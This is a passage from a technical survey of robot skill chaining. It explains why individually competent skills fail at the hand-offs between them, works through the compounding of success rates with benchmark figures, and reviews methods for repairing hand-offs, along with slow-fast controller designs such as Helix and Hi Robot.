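These experiments did not include a method with a fixed interval between subgoals, such as HIRO. A fixed interval keeps each subgoal's duration constant during training, so it avoids the drift that affected HAC. It may still suit the tennis task badly, because the ball can arrive between two deadlines, such as at step 57 when subgoals end at steps 50 and 60.

A timed subgoal also commits the agent until its deadline. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) tests HiTS against two rules for ending a timed subgoal early. One of its tasks is a version of the drawbridge that opens at step 400, 500 or 600, chosen at random in each episode. Another is a version of the platform task in which the moving platform can freeze at any step. If the bridge opens at step 400 while the ship is waiting for a deadline at step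 500, the ship loses 100 steps. Ending the subgoal early would save those steps, but if the termination rule depends on learned values, subgoal durations can again change during training.

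## Why a chain of competent skills fails at the hand-offs

A robot can reach its subgoal and still end up in a state that the next skill can't handle. In *Habitat 2.0* (2021), which introduced a simulator for home robots, hierarchies of independently trained skills did better than flat policies but suffered from "hand-off problems". *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) describes two ways a hand-off can go wrong. The next skill may never have been trained from the state it inherits, as when the household robot opens the cupboard from an unusual side and the grasping policy starts from an unfamiliar position. The inherited state may also make the next skill's task impossible, as when the cup has slid beyond the arm's reach and more training in grasping won't help.

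### The success of a chain as a product

Let $q_i$ be the probability that skill $i$ succeeds, given that every skill before it succeeded. Without retries, a chain of $n$ skills succeeds with probability

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

Researchers usually measure a different number, $a_i$, which is the skill's success rate when it starts from the kind of state it practised on. If $p_i(s)$ is the chance that skill $i$ succeeds from state $s$, then $a_i$ averages $p_i(s)$ over the practice states, and $q_i$ averages it over the states that the earlier skills leave behind. The formula can be rewritten to include both:

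$$P = \big(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n\big) \times \left(\frac{q_1}{a_1}\cdot\frac{q_2}{a_2}\cdots\frac{q_n}{a_n}\right)$$

Failures compound along a chain of skills. Ten skills that each succeed 90 percent of the time will all succeed only $0.9^{10} \approx 35$ percent of the time, even if every hand-off is perfect. For the chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each skill would need a success rate of about 99 percent. Imperfect hand-offs lower the chain's success rate further.

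Suppose the cupboard option and the grasping policy each succeed 90 percent of the time when tested alone. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 81 percent for the pair. But a half-open door counts as a success in the cupboard test, and 30 percent of those successes end with the door half open. If the grasp succeeds 95 percent of the time with the door fully open and 20 percent of the time with it half open, then its success rate after a successful cupboard option is $q_2 = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.725$. The pair succeeds $0.9 \times 0.725 \approx 65$ percent of the time.

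Testing skills separately can therefore miss differences that matter when they are chained. In *VER* (2022), a simulated home robot's picking skill succeeded 90 percent of the time whether or not it could drive the robot's base. On whole household tasks, skills that could drive the base did better because they could correct a bad starting position.

Planners also multiply the skills' probabilities of success. *STAP* (2022) gives each skill a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the skill's value equals its probability of success, and the planner chooses actions that maximise the product of these values over the whole sequence. In one example, a robot must place a block and then push it under a shelf-like receptacle. The best spot for the block depends on both skills, not just on where it is easiest to place.

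Hand-off losses can be small. Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. They trained each later skill from states in which the previous skill had succeeded, and stopped training a skill once it succeeded at least 95 percent of the time in three consecutive tests. In the chain, the three conditional success rates were 95.6, 91.2 and 98.5 percent, which multiply to 85.9 percent. Three skills that each succeed 95 percent of the time would give $0.95^3$, or 85.7 percent, so the hand-offs added little failure.

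The product of the skills' separate success rates is the rate to expect from a chain if successes are independent and hand-offs cause no extra failures. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for chained robot skills, calls this product the "Chain Upper Bound", but a chain can exceed it if some scenes are easier than others. Suppose ten skills always succeed in half the scenes and each succeeds 80 percent of the time in the rest. Each skill then averages 90 percent, which gives a product of about 35 percent, but the chain succeeds $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 55$ percent of the time.

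### Independent and continuous runs in CALVIN

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows a series of instructions, such as opening a drawer or turning a block. *Long-VLA* (2025) gives results for a policy called MDT on sequences of five tasks. The table compares these results with what they would be if every task succeeded as often as the first. The last two columns are calculated from the measured ones.

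| Tasks completed in a row | Sequences that got this far | Success on this task, given the earlier ones | Expected from compounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 88.3% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 84.7% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 83.9% | 70.7% |

Compounding would account for about 30 percentage points of the loss by the fifth task, and the falling success rate on later tasks for another 20. Later tasks may also be harder on average, so the researchers ran the same tasks in two ways. In independent runs, each task started from a state like those in the training data. In continuous runs, each task started wherever the previous one had ended, and success on individual tasks was lower than in independent runs.

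MDT handles every instruction with a single network, so hand-off problems can occur even without separate networks. They can arise wherever the training data cover one task at a time.

In a test on a real robot arm, the researchers moved the next object, changed the lighting and added distracting objects between steps. The base policy's success rate dropped by about 50 percent. The previous skill did not cause these disturbances, so the test measures how sensitive the policy is to unfamiliar starting conditions, not how much a normal hand-off reduces the success rate.

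### Errors inside a skill and errors between skills

A policy trained to imitate recorded demonstrations can also go wrong partway through a single skill. A small mistake takes the robot slightly outside the recorded states, where the policy is more likely to make a larger mistake, and the errors build up. Researchers call this compounding error. It is different from the compounding of success rates across a chain of skills.

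A hand-off can fail without any such mistake. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* points out that a skill can end in a legitimate state that is still unfamiliar to the next skill. The cupboard option may follow its demonstrations exactly and finish with the arm to the left of the door, while every grasping demonstration began with the arm on the right.

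Repeating a skill from the same state helps distinguish a hand-off failure from bad luck. In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, a skill that succeeded 35 percent of the time from its usual start succeeded at least once in eight attempts, but all eight attempts failed from the state that a previous skill had left. At a 35 percent success rate, eight independent attempts would all fail only about 3 percent of the time.

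### What a finished skill leaves behind

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that had to throw soda cans into a bin it was carrying. It picked up a can but finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin. The placing skill started from that pose and failed because it could not bring the can over the opening. The system had checked only whether the robot held the can after the pick-up, so it did not detect the problem until the placement failed.

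In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) measured how much a change in the robot's pose matters compared with other changes. They used a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. In a simulated tabletop scene, they tested 64 ordered pairs of skills ten times each, changing one thing at a time before the second skill began.

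| State when the second skill starts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its usual starting state | 98.0% |
| Exactly as the first skill left it | 14.2% |
| Arm back in its starting pose | 82.8% |
| Arm back, and moved objects hidden from the cameras | 84.5% |
| Arm back, and moved objects physically put back | 92.8% |

Returning the arm to its starting pose recovered 69 of the 84 points lost. Most of the remaining loss came from objects the first skill had moved. Hiding those objects from the cameras made no significant difference, and the arm still hit something in about 17 percent of runs. Putting them back cut collisions to 2 percent. For example, the robot could reliably push a plate across the table, but it failed all ten times after opening a drawer, because its arm followed its usual path into the drawer. Hiding the drawer from the cameras didn't help, but with the drawer closed the robot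 succeeded all ten times.

Whether an object left out of place causes trouble depends on the next skill. An open drawer caused five of the nine skills that could follow to fail at least 60% of the time, while three others succeeded at least 90% of the time. A planner given only the information that the drawer was open could not predict which skills would fail.

Resetting the arm barely helped the chains in *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift*, but the simulator already returned the arm to its starting pose between skills, so this result does not contradict the finding about the arm. Across ten three-skill chains, 88.5 percent of runs completed the first skill, 34.3 percent the first two, and only 7.6 percent all three. The second skill therefore succeeded in 39 percent of the runs that reached it and the third in 22 percent, whereas the skills averaged 79 percent when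 run alone.

When a skill stalled, the researchers restored parts of the scene to see which mattered. On ten of the twenty chains, selected because the original policies succeeded at most 30 percent of the time, success was 9.8 percent with no reset, 13.2 percent with only the arm reset, 21.2 percent with the arm and drawers reset, and 26.8 percent with the arm and the other displaced objects reset. Restoring everything raised it to 51.8 percent. Three skills that each succeed 79 percent of the time would complete a chain 49 percent of the time, so removing the hand-off changes brought success back to roughly what compounding alone predicts. Across all twenty chains, full restoration raised success from 28.6 to 60.0 percent.

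### Changes in what the robot sees

Some policies also fail when something irrelevant to the task looks different. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one skill puts a potato in a bowl and the next moves the bowl to a cabinet. The second skill's demonstrations all used an empty bowl. The potato doesn't stop the robot from moving the bowl, but it changes the camera image, which may make the policy fail. Yang and colleagues call this problem observation space shift.

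To measure it, they took 44 single-skill tasks and randomly changed each scene, for example by opening a drawer or adding an object. They tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, and three small imitation-learning policies with different network designs. The table shows average success rates over all 44 tasks.

| Policy | Original scene | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
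| BC-RESNET-RNN | 43% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| BC-RESNET-T | 83% | 67% | 55% | 49% |
| BC-VIT-T | 84% | 74% | 53% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | 81% | 54% | 46% | 35% |

Yang and colleagues report that a single change reduced the four policies' success by an average of 67, 35, 34 and 54 percent on the tasks that got worse, which were between half and two-thirds of the total. Across all tasks, the relative drops were about 42, 19, 12 and 33 percent. Even these smaller drops matter in a long chain, because each finished skill can add another change. Training on nearly 30 times as many demonstrations, with more varied scenes, helped only the weakest policy, whose success rose from 25 to 31 percent.

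The benchmark's rules prevent the changes from interfering with what a skill requires or is meant to achieve. But an allowed change can still leave an object in the arm's usual path, so some of the loss may come from collisions. Zhang, Xiang and Chen found that changes in appearance alone had almost no effect, but they used a large pretrained model and note that visual changes may do more harm to narrower policies.

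### The BEHAVIOR-1K experiment

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures* trained a library of skills on demonstrations from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, and compared how the same skills performed alone and in chains. An AI planner chose which skill to run next. Every 200 simulator steps, a vision-language model used images from the robot's head and wrist cameras to judge whether the skill had finished. If it hadn't, the robot could keep going, try again or follow a new plan, within a limit of twice the length of the human demonstration.

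To test the skills separately, the researchers started each one from a clean state taken from a demonstration. Picking up succeeded 28 times out of 29, opening doors 7 out of 7, placing objects on surfaces 6 out of 6 and placing them in containers 11 out of 13. Moving to a target succeeded 27 times out of 35, and closing doors 4 out of 6.

The robot then attempted ten tasks three times each. A person watched the videos and measured how much of a reference plan the robot completed.

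| Task | Steps in the reference plan | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the radio | 4 | 50.0% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 8 | 45.8% |
| Move boxes to storage | 10 | 30.0% |
| Pick up trash | 12 | 22.2% |
| Put shoes on a rack | 14 | 11.9% |
| Bring in wood | 13 | 10.3% |
| Cook hot dogs | 13 | 10.3% |
| Set mousetraps | 12 | 8.3% |
| Freeze pies | 26 | 6.4% |
| Hide Easter eggs | 12 | 0.0% |

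Average progress over the thirty runs was 19.5 percent. In the one round of ten tasks that the researchers analysed in detail, the robot completed only the radio task. They sorted 130 failed attempts from that round by cause:

- In 58 attempts, the robot reached the right place but the action failed. This included 31 grasps that didn't close or hold, 15 handles or buttons that didn't respond, and 12 misplaced objects.
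- In 37, the target was out of view or the robot went to the wrong object.
- In 35, the robot stopped too far away for the next skill to reach the target.

The researchers treat all three groups as failures to transfer from clean starts to chained ones, because the same skills worked when tested alone. This fits the last group best. A robot that has to search for an object faces a different task from one that starts with the object in view. The counts also include repeated attempts from the same bad position, and nearly a quarter of the failures came from moving boxes. The number of attempts in the last group also depends on what counts as arriving. The checker recorded 35 such failures when the robot had to come within arm's reach, but 23 when it only had to reach the target area.

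Two of the researchers checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed that 20 of 21 reported failures were real. They did not check the causes the model assigned, or audit its reported successes in the same way. In the detailed round, the model passed 15 of 16 attempts on the wood task, where the robot averaged only 10.3 percent progress over the three rounds. Some of those attempts may have been steps outside the reference plan, but the model may also have accepted unfinished work.

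Liu and colleagues saw that second problem in MobiAgent. Its checker registered the robot as having reached the bin while it was still too far away, and the next skill kept grasping at something out of reach. The chain formula counts this as a failure of the first skill, although the log would show a failed pick-up.

### How much compounding can explain

The 12-step trash task gives a rough test of whether the low progress needs a hand-off explanation at all. If a robot stops at its first failure, its expected progress is

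$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{k=1}^{12} a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$$

If the steps repeat the cycle of moving, picking up, moving and placing in a container, the expected progress at the skills' separate success rates is about 37 percent, but the measured progress is 22.2 percent.

The real order may differ from this cycle, since Liu and colleagues list 12 steps for the same activity. The robot goes to the bin and picks it up, then moves to each of three soda cans, picks it up and puts it in the bin, and finally sets the bin down. This order raises the prediction to about 41 percent. The robot was also allowed to retry. If it could attempt every step twice, and the second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, it would average about 84 percent. Compounding at the measured rates therefore leaves much of the result unexplained.

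The samples are small, however. A skill that succeeds 27 times out of 35 could plausibly have a true success rate between about 61 and 88 percent. If the rate for moving were 61 percent, the prediction without retries would be 25 percent, close to what the researchers measured in three runs. The two settings were also scored differently, by a vision-language model with human review in the separate tests and by one person in the chains, who gave no credit for valid plans in a different order. The gap between 41 and 22 percent is consistent with hand-off losses but isn't a reliable estimate of their size.

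The low progress is also not inherent to the task, since MobiAgent built its skills on the same base model, π0.5, and finished the trash task in 6 of 10 trials. Across its four BEHAVIOR-1K tasks, MobiAgent succeeded in 88.6 percent of the picking attempts it reached, 75 percent of the attempts to place an object in a container, and all attempts to move or to place an object on a surface. At those rates, a single pass through the trash task would succeed only about 26 percent of the time. The comparison is approximate because the rates combine all four tasks, but the product formula also leaves out MobiAgent's ability to make a new plan after a failure.

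## Methods for repairing hand-offs between skills

Retrying and replanning help a robot recover from a failed hand-off, but designers can also try to prevent the failure. Let $E_i$ be the states in which skill $i$ can successfully end, and $I_{i+1}$ the states from which the next skill can succeed. Hand-offs work when every state in $E_i$ is also in $I_{i+1}$:

$$E_i \subseteq I_{i+1}$$

A half-open cupboard door breaks this condition for the household robot, because the cupboard skill counts it as a success but the grasp will probably fail. Designers could train the grasping policy to reach around a half-open door, or train the cupboard skill to open the door fully. They could also add a movement that finishes opening the door, or make the robot check the door before grasping.

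### Building the chain backward from the goal

Skill chaining makes the condition part of each skill's definition. Konidaris and Barto (2009), in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, introduced the method, which Klissarov and colleagues describe step by step:

1. The agent learns an option whose subgoal is the goal of the whole task, such as delivering the cup.
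2. From that option's successes and failures, it learns the probability that the option will succeed from each state.
3. It creates another option, whose subgoal is to reach any state where that probability is above a threshold.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each new option until one of them can start from the task's starting state.

With a threshold of 0.9, the cupboard option would count as successful only if it opened the door fully, because the grasp works 95 percent of the time with the door fully open and 20 percent with it half open. If the estimates are accurate and the starting state also meets the threshold, a chain of three options succeeds at least $0.9^3 \approx 73$ percent of the time.

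Roboticists had earlier pictured such policies as funnels. Each policy takes a wide range of starting states to a narrow range of end states, and a chain works if the narrow end of each funnel fits inside the wide end of the next.

Deep skill chaining uses neural networks to apply the method to states with many variables. The agent may be unsure where an option works, so it adds its uncertainty to the estimated probability of success when deciding whether to run the option, and subtracts it when choosing a target for another option. It therefore tries the grasp from positions it is unsure about but does not train the cupboard option to end in them.

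The method doesn't need a simulator that can reset to any state. But the agent must reach the final goal before it can learn the first option, so it needs demonstrations or some other way to explore. An option with a small initiation set also gives the option before it a small target to hit. Each subgoal also needs a clear definition of success.

Konidaris and Barto found that skill chaining improved performance in a difficult task with continuous states, and Klissarov and colleagues report that skill chaining learns goal-reaching tasks from less experience than flat methods. These results measure learning on the whole task, so they don't show how much the method reduces hand-off failures.

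### Training a skill from its predecessor's end states

Skills can also learn in the order in which they run. Nouri and colleagues did this for their simulated arm, which reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it:

1. Train the first skill from the task's usual starting states until it is reliable.
2. Run it 500 times and save the complete state of the simulator at the moment each run succeeds.
3. Train the next skill, starting each practice run from a saved state chosen at random.
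4. Repeat for each later skill.

Training took about 132,000 steps for reaching, 47,000 for grasping and 16,000 for lifting. In the chain, the success rates of the three skills were 2.2, 2.8 and 0.2 percentage points lower than when each skill ran alone. These losses were small, but Nouri and colleagues did not train a second set of skills without the saved states, so the experiment doesn't measure what those states contributed.

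Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to pick up objects too wide to grip from above (*Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity*). One skill pushed the object against a wall or partly over the edge of the table, and another then grasped it. After training the skills separately, they continued training the grasping skills from states in which the pushing skill had ended. They also added random errors to the pushing skill's target positions. The table shows success on the whole task.

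| Where the robot grasps the object | Objects | Skills trained separately | With further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | Used in training | 49% | 83% |
| Wall | New | 19% | 55% |
| Front edge of the table | Used in training | 75% | 89% |
| Front edge of the table | New | 33% | 68% |
| Left edge of the table | Used in training | 48% | 77% |
| Left edge of the table | New | 13% | 54% |

The gains are large, but they combine the effects of the new starting states and the noisy targets.

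This method relies on a simulator that can restore any saved state. Nouri and colleagues also had to match the arm controller's internal target to each restored pose, because otherwise a disturbance on the first step could destabilise training. A real robot would have to run all the earlier skills before each practice attempt. If each skill succeeds 90 percent of the time, only $0.9^9 \approx 39$ percent of runs would reach the tenth skill.

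Hand-offs can become harder as a chain gets longer. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* that a skill trained from a wider range of starting states often ends in a wider range of states too. Suppose the first skill leaves an object within 2 centimetres of its usual place, and each later skill increases that spread by half. After ten skills, the object could be $2 \times 1.5^9 \approx 77$ centimetres away. The spread doesn't grow like this if skills narrow the range of states, as grasping a cube does by fixing its position relative to the gripper.

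### Shaping where a skill ends

T-STAR, the method Lee and colleagues propose, limits this spread by rewarding each skill for ending where the next can start. A neural network called a discriminator, $D_{i+1}(s)$, learns to output 1 for states from which skill $i+1$ has succeeded and 0 for states in which skill $i$ ended. The reward for skill $i$ is then

$$R_i = \lambda_1 R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda_3\, D_{i+1}(s)$$

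where the $\lambda$s are weights. $R_{\text{task}}$ rewards progress on the skill's own job, and $R_{\text{imitation}}$ rewards behaviour that resembles demonstrations. The last term applies only in states where skill $i$ succeeds. It is an exit reward that the system learns from data.

The cupboard option earns 1 as soon as the door is half open. Its hard pull is worth 0.94 and its gentle pull 0.90, so it learns the hard pull. Suppose the last term has a weight of 0.2, and the discriminator gives 0.1 to the half-open door that the hard pull leaves and 0.9 to the fully open door that the gentle pull leaves. The hard pull is then worth $0.94 \times 1.02 \approx 0.96$ and the gentle pull $0.90 \times 1.18 \approx 1.06$, so the option learns the gentle pull instead.

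T-STAR first trains each skill separately, then trains them all further, starting some runs from the states their predecessors left and updating the discriminators as the skills change. Lee and colleagues compared it with policy sequencing on a simulated arm that assembled a table and a chair, each in four stages. Policy sequencing also trains skills from their predecessors' end states, but it doesn't reward a skill for ending in states from which the next skill can succeed. T-STAR completed the table 87 percent of the time and the chair 56 percent, against 59 and 0 percent for policy sequencing. On the chair, policy sequencing learned the first three stages but not the last, because the third skill left the parts in too many different arrangements. The arm returned to a central pose after each stage, so the remaining hand-off problems came mainly from the arrangement of the furniture parts.

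The method needed 200 demonstrations for each stage, which a scripted controller supplied. It also needed a simulator that could start from each stage, a success signal for each stage, and about 100 million steps in addition to the initial training.

Tamura, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillWeave*, change where a skill ends without any retraining. Their skills are diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of motor commands from random noise and can therefore propose a different sequence each time. Near the end of a skill, the robot does the following:

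1. It generates several possible command sequences from the current skill.
2. It predicts the pose in which each sequence would leave the arm and hand.
3. It compares each pose with those at the start of the next skill's demonstrations.
4. It carries out the sequence that ends closest, then repeats the process until it is close enough to start the next skill or reaches a time limit.

The distance from a predicted pose $s$ to the next skill's starting poses is an average over the $K$ nearest of them:

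$$d(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s' \in \text{nearest } K} \text{dist}(s,s')$$

If $K$ is 2 and one sequence would end 4 and 6 centimetres from its nearest demonstrated starts, its score is 5. Another sequence that would end 1 and 3 centimetres away scores 2, so the robot chooses that one. (The real measure also includes joint angles, on a common scale.)

Tamura and colleagues tested this on a real robot hand, with 20 attempts at each of three tasks: rotating a cube, removing a nut and putting it away, and preparing a kettle. Steering raised successes from 2 to 9 for the cube, from 0 to 3 for the nut and from 1 to 4 for the kettle, which increased the average success rate from 5 to 27 percent. Based on the skills' separate success rates, the expected average without hand-off losses was 30 percent. Steering therefore removed most of the hand-off loss, but the tasks still usually failed because the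 skills themselves were weak.

Steering can only choose among movements the current skill already produces. If the skill always finishes on the left of the cupboard, no sample will end on the right. The distance also ignores objects, so steering can correct the arm's pose but cannot close a drawer that the previous skill left open. In Zhang, Xiang and Chen's tabletop experiments, the arm's pose caused most of the hand-off loss, but moved objects also contributed.

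### Adding a movement between two skills

A transition policy leaves both skills unchanged and moves the robot from the end of one to a good starting state for the next. Lee, Lim and others proposed the idea in 2019. Lee and colleagues report that it fails when an object has to move before the next skill can start, or when the robot is too far from any suitable starting state. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *LodeStar*, add that the method assumes random exploration is enough to find the connecting movement, and that it covers only simple, predefined skills.

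LodeStar calculates the connecting movements instead of finding them by exploration. It starts from a few human demonstrations, such as 15 for screwing in a light bulb, and divides them into skills and the movements between them. It trains each skill in a simulated copy of the scene, from a wide range of starting states, and then prepares the connections:

1. It picks a random end state of one skill and a random starting state of the next.
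2. A motion planner, a program that calculates collision-free paths, finds a smooth movement between them. The system discards any path that hits something or misses its target.
3. A neural network learns from the remaining paths how to move between skills and when to give control to the next one.

Planning the path on the real robot would be slower, and someone would have to choose which starting state to aim for. In simulation, the system can prepare for many combinations in advance.

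On the light bulb task, the full LodeStar system succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts on a real robot, and a version without the transition stage succeeded in 6. That difference could easily be chance, but the full system also did better in simulation, with a success rate of 74 percent compared with 62 percent. Across three real tasks, LodeStar's average success rate was at least 25 percentage points higher than those of the other methods, which included T-STAR. Those methods also trained their skills differently, so the connecting movements explain only part of that gap.

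The approach requires a detailed simulation of each scene, and Wan and colleagues built these simulations from photographs. They manually separated objects with moving parts and did not test soft objects, which are hard to simulate.

### Checking that the next skill can start

The BEHAVIOR-1K study, *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, proposes a stricter test for moving on to the next skill. The robot would advance only if

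$$\phi \wedge \rho$$

where $\phi$ means that the current skill has achieved its own goal, $\rho$ means that the robot is ready for the next skill, and $\wedge$ means "and". A condition like $\rho$, which is either true or false, is called a predicate. The study includes a template for each type of next skill, such as these:

- Before picking something up, the robot must be able to see the object and reach it with its gripper. Seeing it across the room isn't enough.
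- Before putting something in a container, the robot must be holding the object, and the container must be within reach with its opening accessible.
- Before closing a door, the door must be open, and the robot must be able to see and reach its handle or edge.

The container template might have caught the failure in MobiAgent, where the robot picked up a soda can but held it too far from the bin.

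The researchers have not yet tested the full set of templates. They tested one simpler rule, which counted a movement as finished only when the robot was within arm's reach of its target. The robot solved one of ten tasks, turning on the radio, under this rule and none under a looser rule that only required it to reach the right area. Attempts to move to a target rose from 74 under the looser rule to 99 under the stricter one. Each rule had one run per task, so a single extra success is weak evidence.

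A check can show that the robot isn't ready for the next skill, but the robot still needs a skill that can get it ready. In this study, the robot more often ran out of time trying to reach a suitable state than moved on too early. The templates also leave out obstacles, such as an open drawer in the arm's path.

### Using the same skills in a different order

Tuning a skill to its neighbours can make it less useful in other sequences. The nine skills in the BEHAVIOR-1K study's library form $9 \times 8 = 72$ ordered pairs of different skills. If each pair needed its own tuning, a tenth skill would add 18 more pairs to tune. Even tuning every pair might not be enough, because a drawer that the robot opened two skills ago can still block its arm. There are $9 \times 8 \times 8 = 576$ sequences of three skills in which no skill runs twice in a row.

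| Method | What a new order of skills requires | Needs a simulator that can reset to chosen states |
|---|---|---|
| Skill chaining | New options, if the existing ones don't lead to the goal | No |
| Training from predecessors' end states | More training for each skill with a new predecessor | Yes |
| Rewards for ending well (T-STAR) | More training for the skills on both sides of a new hand-off | Yes |
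| Steering (SkillWeave) | No training, if the next skill has demonstrations | No |
| Planned connections (LodeStar) | New connecting movements, and more training for the network that chooses skills | Yes |
| Readiness templates | No training | No |

Rewarding a skill for ending well is also difficult when several skills could come next. After picking up a can, the arm should finish high if the next skill drops the can into a bin, and low if it puts the can on the floor. One fixed policy can't end in both positions. Designers could give the policy the next skill as an input, but it would then have to learn a different ending for each.

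Steering and readiness checks depend only on the next skill, so nine sets of starting poses or nine templates would cover all 72 pairs. But Tamura and colleagues ran their skills only in fixed sequences of two or three, so their experiments don't show whether steering works as well in new orders.

Designers can also choose a standard state for hand-offs. The navigation experiment by Nouri and colleagues used two skills in a simulated grid of four rooms. One skill walked to a chosen square, and the other crossed a doorway, always starting from the square in front of it. The researchers trained the walking skill from every free square in a room, including those where the crossing skill ended, so they could alternate the two skills as often as a route required. The agent reached the goal 55.5 percent of the time in floor plans it had never seen, following routes that the researchers had written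 by hand.

Moving a robot arm back to a fixed pose after every skill, as in the furniture experiment, has a similar effect. It takes extra time and doesn't reset the objects. Resetting the objects as well can undo the robot's progress. For example, a cupboard has to stay open until the robot has taken out the cup.

Adding a skill at the end of a chain is easier, because the earlier skills don't have to change. Nouri and colleagues kept their reaching, grasping and lifting skills fixed and trained a new skill to place the cube on top of another, starting from states in which the lifting skill had ended. The robot lifted the cube in 385 of 450 attempts and then stacked it in 322 of those, an overall success rate of 71.6 percent. They did not test adding a skill in the middle of the chain, where the next skill would start from states it had not been trained on, and they left reusing a skill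 after different predecessors to future work.

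## Slow and fast controllers running at the same time

In most of the examples so far, the high-level policy chooses instantly. On a real robot, a large model may need a tenth of a second or more to produce an instruction, and the robot's hand keeps moving in the meantime. Many current robots therefore run two models at once. A large, slow model works out what to do, and a small, fast one controls the motors, following the latest instruction until a new one arrives.

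### How old an instruction gets

Suppose the slow model issues 8 instructions a second and the fast one issues 200 motor commands a second. Each instruction stays in force for 125 milliseconds, or 25 motor commands. If the slow model also takes 125 milliseconds to turn a camera image into an instruction, the instruction is based on an image that is 125 milliseconds old when the instruction arrives and 250 milliseconds old when the next one replaces it. A hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels 12.5 centimetres in 250 milliseconds.

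In general, if the slow model takes $L$ seconds to compute an instruction and delivers one every $P$ seconds, the age of the current instruction runs from $L$ to $L+P$, with an average of

$$L + \frac{P}{2}$$

In the example, the average is 187.5 milliseconds, or about 9 centimetres of hand movement. If somebody takes the cup at a random moment, the robot also waits 187.5 milliseconds on average for an instruction that accounts for this.

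Designers can shorten $P$ by running a second copy of the slow model on another processor, halfway out of step with the first. That cuts the maximum age from 250 to 187.5 milliseconds. Making the model twice as fast cuts it to 125, because this halves both $L$ and $P$ when the model runs continuously.

A vaguer instruction stays valid for longer, but it leaves more for the fast model to work out. Suppose the cup was 30 centimetres in front of the hand when the camera took the image, and the hand has since moved 12.5 centimetres towards it. Following the instruction "move 30 centimetres forward" would now overshoot the cup by 12.5 centimetres. The instruction "pick up the cup" would still be correct, because the fast model has newer images and can work out the remaining distance itself.

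### How robot developers divide the work

Figure's *Helix* controls the upper body of a humanoid robot, including its individual fingers. Its slow network is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. This network has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. The fast network has 80 million parameters and issues 200 commands a second. Each network has its own processor on the robot. The slow one writes a single vector to shared memory, and the fast one combines the latest vector with its own current images.

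Figure doesn't give the slow network's computing time. If the network starts each update as soon as it finishes the last, its vector can be 222 to 286 milliseconds old by the time the next one replaces it.

Figure trained both networks together by imitation, on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating the robots remotely. Training passed the error between the fast network's commands and the recorded ones back through the vector into the slow network. The slow network therefore learns to put into the vector whatever helps the fast one reproduce the recordings, with no meaning fixed in advance.

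During training, Figure also gave the two networks inputs from different moments, with a gap that matched the delay on the real robot. Without this gap, the fast network would learn to treat the vector as a description of the present. On the robot, it would then receive vectors that described the hand several centimetres from its current position, a mismatch that never occurred in training. With the gap, it can learn to allow for the delay. But a fixed gap can't match every age of the vector. In the example above, a gap set to the average age of 187.5 milliseconds would be wrong by up to 62.5 milliseconds in either direction, or about 3 centimetres of hand movement.

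The fast network also outputs an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which serves as a learned termination function and makes it easier to run behaviours in sequence. Figure says its robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it reports no success rates and no test of the fast network without the slow one.

Other systems pass text between the levels. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence in which a vision-language model turns a request such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" into short commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A second model turns each command into movements. The upper model chooses a command again after one second, or immediately if the user speaks.

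Under this rule, the delay depends on how new information reaches the robot. If the user says "leave it alone", the robot waits only for the upper model to compute a new command. If somebody silently takes the lettuce, up to a second can pass before the upper model even starts. Similarly, if a skill finishes at a random moment between two checks, the next command is late by half a second on average, plus the computing time. Skills last between one and three seconds, so this delay can be a sizeable share of the task unless the lower model does something useful while it waits. Shi and colleagues mention detecting when a command is complete as an alternative, but found that the simple timer worked well.

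Both levels learned by imitation. Recordings of remotely operated robots were cut into short skills, and each skill was labelled. Another vision-language model invented requests that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The upper level learned to produce the label from the images and the request, and the lower level learned to produce the movements from the images and the label.

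Hi Robot matched users' intentions better and completed more tasks than flat policies, which have to interpret the whole request themselves. Shi and colleagues expect the upper level to help when a request is complex, unfamiliar or involves a conversation. They note that the robot can skip the upper level for a simple request that the lower level has already learned.

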